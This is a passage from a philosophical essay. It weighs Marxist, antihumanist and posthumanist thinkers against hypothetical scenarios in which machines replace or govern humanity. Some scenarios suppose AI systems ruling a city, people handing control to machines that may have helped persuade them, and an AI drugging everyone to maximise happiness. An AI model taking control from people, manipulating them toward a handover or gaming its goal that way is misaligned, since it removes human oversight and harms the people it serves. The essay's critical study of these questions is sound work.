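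He finds the basis for this in Marx's description of people as suffering, needy creatures. Some of their suffering comes from class and some from nature, but he thinks later Marxists have dealt almost entirely with class. One exception was the Bolshevik leader Leon Trotsky, who predicted in *Literature and Revolution*, published in the 1920s, that people under communism would bring first breathing, then digestion and reproduction, under the control of reason, "within necessary limits". Eventually they would turn themselves into a "higher social biologic type". Trotsky argued by analogy with the economy, where communists were replacing a blind market with a plan. He thought people who had stopped crawling "before God, kings and capital" would not then submit to the blind laws of heredity. The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky also expected a new human being, one who would resemble the old "in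 name only".

Trotsky's method for getting there included "artificial selection" and collective experiments on the body, which should make anyone worry about who would do the selecting. In 2014 Steinhoff reported the sociologist James Hughes's suggestion that the left and transhumanism parted ways after Nazi eugenics. Steinhoff also said that Stalin's party tried to direct a whole society down to its details and produced horrors, and that transhumanists should be just as wary of leaving the remaking of nature to a "tiny corporate elite".

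The Italian scholar Sebastiano Timpanaro agreed with Trotsky about the problem but rejected his conclusion. In the 1970s he wrote that illness, decay and death are "nature's oppression of man", and that Marxists had avoided the subject in two ways. Some said that under communism people would feel so much at one with society that death would no longer trouble them. Timpanaro thought this noble but useless, because if a change of attitude could deal with death, it could also deal with capitalism, and nobody would need a revolution. Others trusted in technology. He expected it to cure many diseases and lengthen life, but never to close the gap between what bodies can do and what people want. Progress against these limits would be "reformist, and not revolutionary", and he thought that hoping for more was science fiction.

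Timpanaro's retort about attitudes also counts against Noonan, who expects people to accept death calmly in a good society and who values suffering for the relationships it creates. Hardship in a sweatshop also creates solidarity, but no socialist would keep the sweatshop for that reason. Noonan can answer that life would still be human without sweatshops but not without any dependence. This is probably right about the word "human", but he then has to explain why human life in that sense is worth keeping, and for that he again needs the premise about care.

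Steinhoff answers Timpanaro with an objection the British philosopher Kate Soper made in 1979, that nobody ever experiences nature in a pure form. Everyone dies, but death "comes in a thousand different ways". A miner who dies of dust in his lungs at forty-five and a duchess who dies in her sleep at ninety both die of biological causes, but class shapes how each of them dies. Soper wanted to stop Timpanaro from passing off social facts as natural ones. Steinhoff applies her point to the future, arguing that if people can't separate the natural part of death from the social part today, they can't say which part will still be beyond their control in five hundred years. On this view, Timpanaro's line between what people can and can't control only reflected the limits of medicine in his day. Steinhoff had gone further in 2014, suggesting that death may turn out to be a reified force, because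 once people are able to prevent it, it will continue only if they decide that it should.

This is hard to fault as a conditional. But Soper's point doesn't show that death will ever become optional, since everyone still dies, however much the ways of dying vary. Steinhoff only needs to keep the question open, and he does, but he then goes further. He says that his argument is about what people are and is not primarily an ethical one, yet he ends by calling nature "an enemy of humanity", alongside capital and religion. The fact that people could change something is not a reason to change it. The comparison with capital is also loose, because employers profit from low wages and nobody profits from arthritis in the same way. Socialists can want a cure for arthritis without believing that it oppresses them.

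Steinhoff is more careful about what would follow a victory over nature. He thinks new kinds of body would bring new kinds of suffering, some of which we can't yet imagine, and he doesn't expect perfection. He also doubts that better bodies would free anyone by themselves. In a 2014 example, he imagines radically and equally extending the lives of a poor fisherman in Newfoundland and the head of a multinational company. Throughout their longer lives, the fisherman would still depend on dwindling fisheries and the executive would still live off other people's work.

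### From changing people to replacing them

Even if Steinhoff is right that no feature of the human body is beyond criticism, it doesn't follow that machines may take our place. He recommends only changes that people make to themselves. He quotes Marx's description of a humanity that "strives not to remain something he has become", which requires somebody to do the striving. In the transformation case, the woman who takes the gene therapy has descendants who carry on what she began, but if the three companies' machines empty the last town, the people there haven't become anything. Steinhoff's premises remove one objection to machine successors, that they would lack the human form, but don't give anyone a reason to let machines replace us.

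A successionist might still find a use for the end of his paper, where he quotes the poet Giacomo Leopardi, by way of Timpanaro, on a "great alliance of intelligent beings opposed to nature". Intelligent beings don't have to be human, so machines could presumably join. But members of an alliance expect to survive it, so the phrase is weak support for a future without humans.

The other is suffering, which does pose a danger, because a world without people contains no human suffering. Steinhoff mentions the scholar Eugene Kamenka, who attributes to Marxism an ethics founded on the wish to remove suffering. If that were the whole of Marxist ethics, a painless extinction would count as success. Steinhoff avoids this conclusion because he values self-production, and suffering matters to him mainly as an obstacle to it. But valuing self-production is an ethical commitment, and he needs it even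 though he claims to describe only what human beings are.

### Mason: why refuse a machine that governs well?

The British journalist Paul Mason fears that people will hand over control long before anyone replaces them. *Governments are now controlling us through phone algorithms*, an extract from his book *Clear Bright Future: A Radical Defence of the Human Being* (2019), asks readers to imagine a machine that could run the country better than the government does. Would they let it make all the important decisions in their lives if they would be happier that way? Mason hopes they would scorn the idea, then asks them to replace the word "machine" with "market". He says that millions of people have let market forces shape their behaviour and overrule their democratic rights for thirty years, so they already have some experience of giving up control. Industry has also spent two centuries moving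 workers "to the side" of the process, where they watch machines instead of controlling them. Mason thinks humanity may step aside permanently once machines can give themselves instructions.

This plausibly explains how the people of Leeds might have come to accept their system, but it gives them no reason to reject it. Someone who disliked the market because it made people poor might be delighted with a machine that makes them comfortable, so Mason needs a reason to object to the machine even when it governs well.

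He supplies one in an interview with The Beaver, a student newspaper at the London School of Economics, titled *If Brexit's the worst thing that happens to Britain, I'll be relieved*. Autonomous machines, he says, will ask us on what basis we demand control over them, and we can't answer without a theory of human nature. His own theory is Marxist: evolution made people, by accident, into engineers, imaginers, language users and co-operators, who could in time free themselves from want and transform themselves as they did so. In his talk *A Radical Defence of the Human Being*, Mason calls this a telos, Aristotle's word for the end towards which a thing develops. He doesn't think it is guaranteed, but it gives him a reason to object to machines that follow a simpler rule. In an interview with The Quietus, *Popular Front 2.0*, he imagines asking an AI to run society for the greatest happiness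 of the greatest number, and the AI inventing a morphine aerosol to squirt up everyone's nose. People would no longer be unhappy, but they would also stop developing.

Mason's list of what is special about people causes more trouble. According to *Paul Mason's Socialist Humanist Manifesto*, a friendly review of the book in IMHO Journal, he regards these traits as unique to humans: constant learning, consciousness and reason, imagining things before creating them, living in ordered groups, and language. The reviewer wanted more about animals, since Mason admits that chimpanzees and baboons also live in groups. Machines are a bigger problem for the list. If people may demand control because only they can do certain things, their claim weakens whenever a machine learns to do one of them, and within four years chatbots could use language. A reader who commented under the review prefers a criterion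 from the French philosopher Lucien Sève, that no animal species has a social history in which each generation builds on what the last one did. Sève's criterion is better, but AI systems that design their own successors might come to meet it.

People don't need to be unique to demand control. A tenant can demand a say in how her building is run because she lives there, without proving that she is cleverer than the landlord. The people of Leeds could make the same claim against a system that surpassed them in every respect. Mason's telos is useful instead for explaining why they shouldn't give up their say in exchange for a good flat. If people are able to free and develop themselves together, a city whose residents no longer decide anything together has lost something, however comfortable they are.

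Mason also charges academic antihumanists with helping to prepare people for machine rule. Later, in *Artificial intelligence and the end of capitalism*, ten years after his book *Postcapitalism*, he stresses a more immediate danger. He writes that long before a machine out-thinks us, the owners of digital technology will gain more power than any monopolist or dictator of the past 200 years. He would use automation to expand free time and activity outside the market, which he distinguishes from a communism based on state ownership.

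### Demarty: what a socialist society would use AI for

Paul Demarty, a communist who works in software, calls himself "a humanist by inclination". In *Artificial intelligence, human flourishing*, published in the British paper Weekly Worker, Demarty (2025) describes a revolution that the mass of people carry out themselves, which brings the economy under democratic control and makes human flourishing its overriding aim. He finds it "utterly inconceivable" that anyone could plan an economy well without machine learning, which companies like Amazon already use to plan their operations.

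He draws two rules from these aims. First, because planning must be democratic, the planners must publish the source code and training data of their AI systems, so that ordinary people can make decisions with the help of experts. Second, because the aim is flourishing, machines should take over drudgery and dangerous work but not "higher and more human pursuits", which he says rules out AI girlfriends.

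Demarty's description of modern AI systems as "algorithms for making algorithms" suggests that his rule about publication is not enough. Anyone with a little algebra can learn Euclid's method for finding a common divisor in a few minutes, but no person wrote the procedures inside these systems for other people to follow. If that is so, publishing them won't make them understandable. Leeds could put the whole system on a public server and its councillors might still not know why it closed a school. Publication would usefully help experts look for sabotage or bias, but it would fall far short of democratic control.

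Demarty's rule about use conflicts with his belief that such questions "should be up to the people". If the people voted to keep the girlfriends, he could say they had chosen badly, but then flourishing has to mean more than getting what one chooses, and he doesn't say what. He comes closest when he writes about London taxi drivers, whose brains change as they memorise the map of the city, while people with phones get lost in their own streets. An ability that machines make unnecessary tends to disappear, and a council that accepts the planning system's advice every year because it is always good could lose its abilities in the same way.

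Demarty finds talk of superintelligence "a little silly". He would rather ask who is using AI, and for what, than what AI will do. This often works well. When students have chatbots write essays and overworked markers have chatbots grade them, he blames universities that sell degrees, and he has a point. But asking who is using AI assumes that somebody always is. In Leeds there may be nobody, and public ownership of the system wouldn't change that.

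### Verdicts on the four cases

All four writers would condemn *imposed replacement*, though none of them discusses this exact scenario. Steinhoff's warning about a corporate elite covers it, and Mason and Demarty object to the same concentration of power. Noonan would object even if the state had nationalised the three companies first, because he thinks a superintelligence would not be friendly to people, no matter who had owned it.

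They come surprisingly close to agreeing about *rule by machines*. Noonan comes close to rejecting it explicitly when he writes that turning life over to the "equally reified powers of intelligent machines" would defeat the whole purpose of freeing it from capital. Mason rejects such a system outright. Demarty's premises suggest that he would welcome the planning software but be appalled by the council. Steinhoff doesn't discuss the case, but his premises imply that he would object too, because a system that people built and now obey as if it were part of nature is exactly what he means by a reified force.

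They disagree about *transformation*. Steinhoff would accept it if society as a whole steered the changes, but he would object if only rich families could afford them. Noonan's limit allows the first gene therapy and rules out descendants who no longer need anything from each other. But he also says nobody can specify precise limits in advance, so he couldn't tell any particular generation that its step was the one to refuse. Mason expects people to transform themselves and doesn't say how far they should go. Demarty says nothing that would settle the question.

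The *chosen handover* is difficult for both sides, and any verdict has to be an inference. Noonan would surely reject it, but most of his argument wouldn't apply, because nobody in this story is exploited and the machines are kind rather than indifferent. A defender of the handover could even quote his remark about people who have had their fill and make room for new generations. He meant human generations, but to exclude machines he would have to rely on the value of mutual need and on his preference for organic life. Both might well persuade a free humanity that was still undecided. It is less clear what he could say to one that had debated for thirty years and no longer shared that preference.

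Steinhoff has the opposite problem. He leaves it to "collective humanity" to investigate its options and decide whether to take them up, and in this story it has done that. But he wanted people to be free to produce themselves, and people who stop having children stop doing so. He could treat the handover like a contract to become a slave, which many people think nobody has the right to sign, however freely. Or he could accept it as the last free act of a species that owed nothing to its own nature. Neither of his articles gives a principle for deciding between the two.

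## Althusser and Foucault: explaining society without a human essence

Noonan and Steinhoff disagree about what people should become, but both argue from an account of what people are. Althusser thought Marx gave up arguing this way in 1845. If there is no human essence to appeal to, the world may seem to lose nothing when machines replace us, and Mason suspects academic antihumanists of preparing people to accept conclusions like this. Althusser and Michel Foucault, whom he taught in Paris, are good test cases for the charge because both wanted to explain society without starting from "man", and Foucault wrote that man might be nearing his end.

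### Marx's change of mind

After the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev denounced Stalin in 1956, communists across Europe looked for a kinder Marxism, and many found it in Marx's 1844 notebooks. The Soviet Union adopted the slogan "All for Man". In France, according to Viewpoint Magazine's *Underground Currents*, the Communist Party's official philosopher, Roger Garaudy, promoted the young Marx's humanism, which also helped the party find common ground with Catholics and social democrats. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Louis Althusser* (2009) notes that the conclusions Althusser, a party member since 1948, reached in the 1940s resembled those of the humanists he later attacked.

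In *Marxism and Humanism*, Althusser (1964) argued that Marx held two forms of humanism before he rejected humanism altogether. As a young journalist, Marx took freedom and reason to be the human essence, and he expected the Prussian state to become reasonable once a free press had exposed its faults. But the new king, who had made liberal promises as heir to the throne, ruled as a despot. Marx then turned to Feuerbach and described history as people's alienation from their essence, an alienation that a revolution would end. In both periods, he used the idea of a human essence to explain history and to decide what to do about it.

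On Althusser's account, Marx dropped the idea of a human essence in 1845 and began to work with new concepts, including the forces of production (roughly, the tools and skills a society has) and the relations of production (roughly, who owns the tools and who works with them). Althusser thought nobody could learn anything about people until the "myth of man is reduced to ashes". For example, if the Leicester seamstress and the factory owner have the same human essence, it can't explain why she sews and he collects the profit.

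The break is doubtful as a claim about Marx. Geras's evidence from the later writings counts against it, and the theme of alienation returns in *Capital*. In *Essays in Self-Criticism* (1976), Althusser calls this return the only more or less serious objection to his reading. He answers that Marx used alienation as a stand-in for concepts he hadn't yet formed. But Althusser also held that even the mature Marx never set out his own philosophy, so readers have to reconstruct it from his gaps and contradictions. Someone who reads Marx this way can explain away almost any awkward passage. In the same book, Althusser admits that he had described the break as a simple step from error to truth and nearly left out the class struggle, but he still defends the break itself. The dispute matters little here, because whether a human essence can explain society doesn't depend on what Marx thought.

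Althusser's other claim, that humanism is an ideology, sounds harsher than he meant it to. An ideology, in his sense, is the set of images and ideas through which people live their relation to the world. It can refer to something real without explaining it, and it persists even after someone does explain it, just as the sun still looks close to a person who knows how far away it is. The eighteenth-century merchants who declared all men free believed what they said, but the belief was also convenient for them because "free" labourers could sell them their labour.

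### Two explanations of an arrest

Althusser used Stalin's rule as one of his examples. Suppose that in 1937 the police in Kharkiv arrest an engineer because a turbine has failed, and a court convicts him of sabotage.

One explanation starts from what people wanted. Stalin was suspicious and vengeful, the investigator hoped for promotion, and a neighbour wanted the engineer's flat. The official Soviet account after 1956 was of this kind. It blamed the "cult of personality", which meant, more or less, Stalin's character and other people's worship of him.

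The other explanation starts from the positions these people occupied. The economic plan required more electricity than the plant could safely produce, so the managers ran the turbine until it broke and then needed someone to blame. The police had arrest quotas to fill, and no independent court, newspaper or union could obstruct them. A gentler investigator would have signed the same papers or soon been investigated himself.

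Althusser asked how the psychology of one man, Stalin, could come to make so much difference, and any answer has to describe the Soviet state. The question is also worth asking about AI companies, since even a founder without ambition would lose investors to a rival by slowing down.

His own answer was much weaker than his question. In 1964 he placed the trouble in the Soviet state and its ideology, and wrote that the socialist economy had meanwhile developed "without essential damage". Several million peasants had starved after the state took over their farms. The same essay does mention terror and repression, but if those peasants' deaths count as essential damage, his claim shows what the humanists were worried about.

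By 1972 Althusser thought the fault lay deeper, in a belief that rising production would bring socialism by itself. He also pointed out that Stalin's party had kept a humanist slogan, "Man, the most precious capital". He thought that praise of Man and praise of productivity often go together because both let a speaker avoid discussing who owns what and who works for whom.

### History without a subject

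The same year, the British communist philosopher John Lewis criticised Althusser in the journal *Marxism Today* and defended the view that man makes history. In *Reply to John Lewis*, Althusser asks what "make" could mean here. A carpenter makes a table out of wood he didn't make, but Lewis's man makes history out of earlier history, which man also made. Althusser calls him a "little lay god", because only God is supposed to be able to make his own raw material.

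Althusser instead describes history as "a process without a subject", driven by class struggle. He accepts that people act in history as subjects, in the plural, and that no society could run if they didn't. But he denies that there is one Subject, Man or Humanity, whose nature or purposes explain the whole course of events. He doesn't give that role to a class either. In his view, classes don't exist before the struggle between them, because exploitation is what divides people into classes. He criticizes reformists for imagining classes as two football teams that exist before the match.

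Blunden (2007) sees a tension in this, since Althusser gives classes interests and power but still says that history has no subjects. Part of the tension goes away if a class's interests are just those its members share because of their social position. The seamstress and the women beside her can all want a slower machine without the working class being a separate subject that wants it too. But then the interests belong to individual people, who matter more than Althusser's vocabulary suggests.

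His full phrase was "process without a Subject or Goal(s)". Some successionists present AI as humanity's heir, or as what history has been building up to. Althusser never discussed such a view, but his premises rule it out, because on his account there is no single Humanity to have an heir and history has no goal.

### Foucault's face in the sand

Althusser and Foucault both learned from French historians of science, especially Gaston Bachelard and Georges Canguilhem, to expect abrupt breaks in the history of knowledge. Foucault found one at the end of the eighteenth century. In the foreword to the English edition of *The Order of Things*, Foucault (1970) explains that historians had favored mathematics and physics and thought other fields too untidy to have a regular history. He studied those other fields, which dealt with living beings, languages and wealth.

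Before the break, roughly speaking, scholars classified plants by their visible features, treated grammar as a way of putting ideas in order, and studied wealth as a matter of exchange. Afterwards there was biology, the history of languages and an economics based on labour. These sciences described life, speech and work as having laws and histories that no living person had designed. Human beings lived, spoke and worked under those laws, and they were also the ones discovering them. "Man", in Foucault's sense, is this double figure, the knower who is also the thing known. People in 1700 had bodies, debts and plenty of opinions about human nature, but on his account no science was built around that figure. (Hume had announced a "science of man" by 1739, so the date is open to argument, even on a narrow definition.)

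This is the background to the famous last page of *The Order of Things*, where Foucault calls man "an invention of recent date". He writes that if the arrangements of knowledge that produced man were to crumble, man would vanish "like a face drawn in sand at the edge of the sea". The claim is conditional, and Foucault says he can only sense the possibility of such an event and doesn't know what form it would take.

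The end of man in this sense and the end of the species are separate events, and either could happen without the other. If linguists and economists stopped organising their work around the human knower, man would be gone but people would still be alive. In an imposed replacement, the machines might continue to practise anthropology after the last people were gone, and man in this sense would outlast the species.

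### The missing premise

The inference from "there is no human essence" to "the world loses nothing if machines replace us" moves from a claim about explanation to a claim about value. It also needs the premise that the disappearance of something is a loss only if the thing had an essence.

That premise is hard to believe. Welsh has taken words from Latin and English and changed its grammar over the centuries, and no essence of Welsh explains that history. The death of the last speaker would still be a loss, and a speaker could say so without a theory of Welshness. And if having no essence makes people worthless, it makes their successors worthless too, unless machines have an essence that people lack. Anyone who welcomes the replacement of people by machines, as the British philosopher Nick Land has, must therefore have another reason for preferring the machines.

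Neither Althusser nor Foucault asserts the premise. The philosopher Étienne Balibar, who worked with Althusser in the 1960s, observes that "the human" has served both as an essence and as a norm. Marx used it as both in 1844, so his description of what people are was also a complaint about how they live. Antihumanists reject this link between essence and norm, which takes one argument away from opponents of machine rule. Those opponents can no longer say that machine rule is wrong because it separates people from their true being, or that humanity would betray itself by stepping aside.

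Althusser considers the objection that his kind of Marxism "ends by despising men". He answers that *Capital* is full of the sufferings of the exploited and that Marx wrote it to help free them. Althusser says Marx treats people there as mere bearers of economic functions only because capitalism treats them that way, and a theory that left this out would fail to describe what is happening to them. For example, a factory owner values a seamstress for the ninety collars she sews an hour. When a robot can sew two hundred, it takes over her function, and she loses her job and can't pay the rent. This explains her hardship without referring to a human essence.

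However, what Althusser keeps is more useful for explaining how machines replace workers than what happens afterwards. He says that workers learn to fight capitalism from capitalism itself, which gathers them in one place and imposes a discipline that they later turn against their employers. Workers can't learn this in a factory where robots do all the work. In the strict Marxist sense, exploitation means that an owner profits from work he hasn't paid for, so the seamstress's exploitation ends on the day she loses her job. Marx's theory does cover the unemployed, whom employers use to put pressure on those in work, but that only makes sense while employers still want workers. Once they don't, she still needs to eat but has very little to bargain with. An Althusserian account of that situation would have to explain where struggle comes from when production no longer needs people, and Althusser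 had no reason to work one out.

### Why should anyone resist?

The angriest humanist reply to Althusser came from E. P. Thompson, an English historian of the working class. *The Poverty of Theory* (Thompson, 1978) compares Althusser's system to an orrery, a clockwork model of the planets, because its parts move but no one in it acts. Thompson complains that the system has no place for experience, which "walks in without knocking at the door", as when people starve and the survivors think differently about markets. He also argues that Althusser can handle questions of value only in the most abstract way. For Thompson, classes form when people discover that their interests conflict with other people's and start to struggle, think and judge accordingly. Jacobin's *E. P. Thompson Saw the Unmaking of the Working Class* (2024) goes as far as to say that he defined class as the process by which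 class consciousness develops.

Althusser faces the complaints that he can't explain why people resist and that he can't say why they should. He has a decent answer to the first. People act as subjects because they have learned through ideology to see themselves as free persons with rights, and they can use this idea against those who taught it to them. He points out that the bourgeoisie gave workers a political education by enlisting their help to overthrow the old regime. If the women in Leicester strike for their dignity, they need the idea of dignity, even though no science contains it. This is why Althusser grants humanism a "conditional necessity". Communists may attack it, use it or support it, depending on its effect on the struggle, and he expects even a classless society to have some ideology.

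None of this explains why the women *should* win. Althusser counts ethics as ideology too, so any moral reason he gave them would be something people live by rather than knowledge. He can't treat it as a useful fiction for the masses either, because he says that people who try to use an ideology as a tool get caught in it themselves. Thompson isn't obviously better off. Hunger may change what people think about markets, but that doesn't show their new opinions are right.

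It may be unfair to expect this of a theory of society. An epidemiologist who traces cholera to a well doesn't also have to show that cholera is bad. Althusser could likewise say that his theory explains what keeps the women from getting the rest and better pay they want. He could add that rest and better pay are good, though he would have to admit that this claim isn't science.

### The four cases without an essence

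Neither Althusser nor Foucault discussed AI successors, so each verdict here is an inference from their writing on other subjects. Foucault's work supports few inferences, because *The Order of Things* is a history of knowledge and offers no standard for judging any of the four.

*Transformation* would trouble Althusser least. He wrote that even under socialism people must be "ceaselessly transformed" to fit changing conditions, and four centuries of gene therapies and implants might be a case of that. The woman's descendants would not lose an essence at any point. He would want to know whether the changes served everyone or only a ruling class. But he also thought that society must control how people adapt, and he didn't say who should exercise that control, an alarming omission when adapting involves changes to genes.

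He would condemn *imposed replacement* as the owners' last victory in the class struggle, and he probably wouldn't dwell on the characters of the three chief executives. He would also be suspicious if the companies started talking about humanity. When OpenAI says that people must remain in control of the future, an Althusserian would ask which people, and who will own the machines. His theory would give him no basis for judging whether the end of humanity is a further loss, beyond the deaths and the theft.

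In the case of *rule by machines*, the system in Leeds sets the school curriculum. Althusser thought that schools do more than any other institution to fit people for their place in society, so he wouldn't be impressed that the residents are content after forty years of its lessons. But he couldn't say, as a humanist would, that the schools have stifled the residents' real nature, because in his view every society forms its members and there are no unformed residents to compare them with. In a note of 1965 he looked forward to history being "mastered by men's practice", because people would finally understand it. The residents of Leeds don't understand or control their city's government. He would very likely object to this as a communist who wanted people to run their own affairs, but his thesis about explanation wouldn't support the objection.

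An Althusserian would start by doubting the story of the *chosen handover*. "Humanity decides" sounds much like John Lewis's claim that man makes history. Since even a classless society has an ideology, he would ask what had persuaded people over those thirty years that the machines were wiser, and whether the machines had done some of the persuading. If the answers satisfied him, he could not object that anyone was being exploited or that a human essence was being betrayed, but neither could he argue that the machines would fulfil a goal of history. Noonan could still appeal to people's need for one another, and Steinhoff to their power to make themselves. An Althusserian would have to bring in some value from outside the theory, whether to refuse the handover or to agree to it.

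## Posthumanism and communism beyond the human species

Critical posthumanists share Althusser's distrust of a human essence, but they are readier than he was to say what they value. They want people to live on better terms with animals, machines and the rest of the planet. None of the best-known posthumanists endorses successionism, although people who stop thinking of humans as special have one less reason to object to machines taking over. One of these posthumanists started her most famous book because a plan for moving human minds into computers horrified her.

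### Haraway's cyborg

The historian of science Donna Haraway published her essay on cyborgs in 1985, when the Reagan government was planning the missile defences nicknamed Star Wars. In *A Cyborg Manifesto* (Haraway, 2016) she defines a cyborg as a hybrid of machine and organism, and says that everyone has already become one. She means this partly as a description, which fits a man with a pacemaker or a clerk whose computer times her breaks. She also means it as an "ironic political myth", a picture that socialists and feminists could use to think about their own position.

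She argues that three boundaries have broken down. Language, tool use and social behaviour no longer convincingly separate humans from other animals. Machines used to need people to move and design them, but now it is less clear what they can do for themselves: "Our machines are disturbingly lively, and we ourselves frighteningly inert." Electronics have also shrunk so far that people can hardly see the machines that run their lives, which blurs the line between physical and nonphysical things. She doesn't present all this as good news. She says the lightness and portability of the new machines meant "immense human pain in Detroit and Singapore".

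Haraway rejects "unalienated labor" as an ideal for her cyborg. She thinks Marxists tell a story in which people begin in unity, lose it and struggle to get it back, whereas a creature made of parts has no original unity to recover. This is a fair complaint about Marx's "complete return of man to himself", but it matters less than she supposes. Neither Marx nor Dyer-Witheford relied on a golden age, and the seamstress in Leicester can object to sewing ninety collars an hour without believing that anybody was ever whole.

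Even if Haraway is right that no sharp line divides people from machines, successionists can't conclude from this that it hardly matters whether people or machines inherit the Earth. She is describing kinship, and people can accept machines as kin without agreeing that machines should have the Earth to themselves. She also insists on looking at the cyborg world in two ways at once. It could be the final "grid of control on the planet", or a place where people don't fear their "joint kinship with animals and machines", and she thinks that anyone who sees only one of these will be badly misled. The cyborg at its worst, she writes, is a self "untied at last from all dependency, a man in space". This is very close to Noonan's complaint about the Singularity, although Haraway rejects his humanism.

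### Hayles against the upload

In *How We Became Posthuman*, the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles (1999) describes a passage in which Moravec imagines a robot surgeon stripping away a patient's brain layer by layer and transferring the information in each layer to a computer. By the end the skull is empty, and the patient wakes up inside the computer with his consciousness unchanged. Hayles asks how someone as intelligent as Moravec could believe that a mind can be separated from its body, and that the mind would be unchanged even if this were possible.

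She answers that in the 1940s and 1950s, researchers in cybernetics, the study of communication and control in animals and machines, began to treat information as separate from whatever carries it. This assumption is useful to engineers, who want the same message to travel by wire or by radio. Norbert Wiener, one of the field's founders, later suggested that it was theoretically possible to telegraph a human being. By the time Moravec was writing in the 1980s, many people took for granted that a person is a pattern that happens to be stored in a body.

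Hayles replies that thinking depends on the body that does it. The human body has a long evolutionary history that machines don't share, and she says it affects what people do "at every level of thought and action". In an interview with Damiani (2025), in *When We Became Posthuman*, she gives the example of language. People fit their words to their breathing, and much of the emotional force of speech comes from saying it aloud, but a language model produces the words without breath. For the widower in Hull, grief is partly bad sleep, a poor appetite and a hip that hurts on the stairs his wife used to climb with him. A copy of his brain alone would remember all this but would have lost most of what produces it. The copy might be somebody, but it is hard to be sure it would be him.

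Moravec could reply that a better scanner would copy the glands and the gut too, since he thought the pattern that makes someone a person was in the body as well as the head. A simulated hip could then ache on simulated stairs. Nothing in Hayles's book rules this out, but she shows that uploading would take far more than the robot surgeon attempts, and that anyone who promises an unchanged mind has a great deal to prove.

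Her point applies differently to successors that never had human bodies. Moravec called future machines our "mind children", which makes being replaced sound like having descendants. If human thinking depends on human bodies, a system that engineers built from text and run in a data centre is something new rather than a continuation of human life in another medium, and people who hope to live on in it are mistaken about what it is. But this is no reason to think the system lacks a mind or has a worse one. In *Symbiosis From Bacteria to AI with N. Katherine Hayles* (2025), an interview on the podcast The Good Robot, she argues that language models do create meaning, because words get much of their meaning from other words. The word "democracy", for instance, doesn't refer to anything people can touch. So a successionist who claims only that machines would be *better* than people, not that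 they would continue human life, can accept everything she says about bodies.

She also objects on political grounds that uploading preserves what was wrong with humanism, even though it looks like a radical break with it. She borrows from the political theorist C. B. Macpherson the idea of the liberal individual who owns himself and his abilities, "owing nothing to society" for them. This individual *has* a body but isn't one, which allowed philosophers to treat him as universal, since someone without a body seems to have no sex or race. In her view, the "you" that Moravec imagines choosing immortality in a computer is the same owner, exchanging his body for something better. Hayles would prefer a posthumanism that "recognizes and celebrates finitude" and acknowledges that people depend on a material world to survive.

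### Who counted as "Man"

This supposedly universal individual was usually a European man with property. Anticolonial writers made this criticism long before anyone called it posthumanist. Frantz Fanon, a psychiatrist from Martinique who joined the Algerian fight for independence, ended *The Wretched of the Earth* in 1961 by urging his readers to leave behind a Europe that never stopped talking about Man yet killed men wherever it met them. The French state taught the rights of man in its schools while its soldiers tortured prisoners in Algiers. But Fanon kept the idea of the human. He had called for a new humanism in 1952, and in 1961 he wanted the colonised to stop imitating Europe and work out what a "new man" might be, for Europe's sake as well as their own.

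In a 2003 essay, the Jamaican writer and philosopher Sylvia Wynter explained how the exclusion worked. She argues that "Man" is the Western middle class's idea of the human being, which that class mistakes for humanity itself. In the Renaissance, Man was the rational subject of a state, and Europeans described the peoples of the Americas and Africa as irrational by comparison. By the nineteenth century, he had become a successful competitor favoured by evolution, so colonised people and the poor seemed to be those it had passed over. People who believed in either version needed someone excluded from it, such as a woman cutting cane on a plantation, to show what Man was not. Wynter drew on Foucault's history of "man" and added the colonies, which he had mostly left out.

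Fanon and Wynter argue against a definition of the human that was too narrow and served the people who wrote it, but neither gives a reason to think less of humanity. Fanon's complaint only makes sense if the people whom Europeans excluded from that definition were human all along. Wynter describes a struggle between the well-being of Man and the well-being of the human species as a whole, and she sides with the species.

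There is a case for having no definition of the human, since any definition may leave somebody out and philosophers have often failed people with severe disabilities. But we can do without a definition and still keep the category. A hospital treats whoever comes through the door without defining the human, and it is still a hospital for people. Giving up the category also carries a risk for those who have only recently won a place in it. Herbrechter says that for the philosopher Rosi Braidotti, who speaks from a traditionally marginalised position, people who never counted as fully human may already be posthuman. That describes their history well, but they may not find it attractive as a proposal for their future. A man whose great-grandfather was listed beside the mules in a plantation's inventory may want time to enjoy being counted as human before the category is abolished.

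Fanon and Wynter weren't writing about AI, but their criticism of Man seems to count against the usual picture of machine successors too. A being of pure intelligence looks a lot like Man without a body or anyone to care for. Anyone who rejects Man as the model for humanity has reason to be suspicious when engineers present a perfected version of him as humanity's successor.

### Braidotti and equality among living things

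For Braidotti (2019), posthuman thought combines the criticism of Man with "post-anthropocentrism", which rejects the ranking of species with humans at the top. Susen (2022), in *Reflections on the (Post-)Human Condition*, describes this as replacing "species supremacism" with "species egalitarianism".

Braidotti's main concept here is *zoe*, one of two Greek words for life. Introducing an interview with her, Davis explains that *bios* is the political, intelligent side of life, while *zoe* is the "mindless vitality" that carries on whether or not anyone is in rational control. Philosophers have mostly prized *bios*, and Braidotti wants them to value *zoe*. According to the website Critical Posthumanism, she keeps the political equality that oppressed groups use to change society and adds a "zoe-centred" equality, which works by changing what sort of subjects people are. She directs this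 second kind against a capitalism that already treats living things alike in one respect, since companies patent both mice and strains of rice.

This principle can't mean that all living things matter equally. The malaria parasite has mindless vitality, but doctors are right to kill it to save a child. The principle could mean something weaker, for instance that a creature's inability to reason doesn't make its life worthless. Even that would be demanding, given how chickens are kept in broiler sheds.

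In either version, the principle is awkward for successionists, because if superior reason doesn't entitle humans to rule other species, it doesn't entitle machines to do so either. A machine that took over the planet because it was cleverer would restore the old hierarchy with itself at the top. In *The Posthuman*, Braidotti distances herself from "techno-transcendence", which she counts among "fuzzier new age visions". Herbrechter is more willing to discuss machines. He asks whether people should extend their solidarity to technological life forms and answers "Possibly", as long as nobody thinks such beings are above the need to preserve biodiversity.

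### Caurine's ecological councils

Braidotti mostly wants people to change how they think of themselves. In *Communist Reconstruction and the Limits of the Human Species*, an essay for the magazine Heatwave, the communist writer J. Caurine asks what a society would have to do differently. Communists have usually imagined the human species taking charge of its own development. Engels expected humanity to master nature through science, and the Italian communist Amadeo Bordiga called communism "a life plan for the species". Caurine objects that "humanity" in this sense is a product of capitalism, so communists shouldn't build their programme on it.

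The argument is roughly that under capitalism, most people live by selling their ability to work. Employers treat this ability as interchangeable, so a seamstress and the man who packs her shirts both count as hours of human labour in general. What they share as sellers of labour comes to look like their common humanity, while the cotton, the electricity and the sewing machine are classed as things that can't produce a profit by working. Caurine therefore claims that "The human being is nothing other than a ritual of capital." On this view, once nobody has to sell labour, the distinction between humans and such things no longer serves a purpose.

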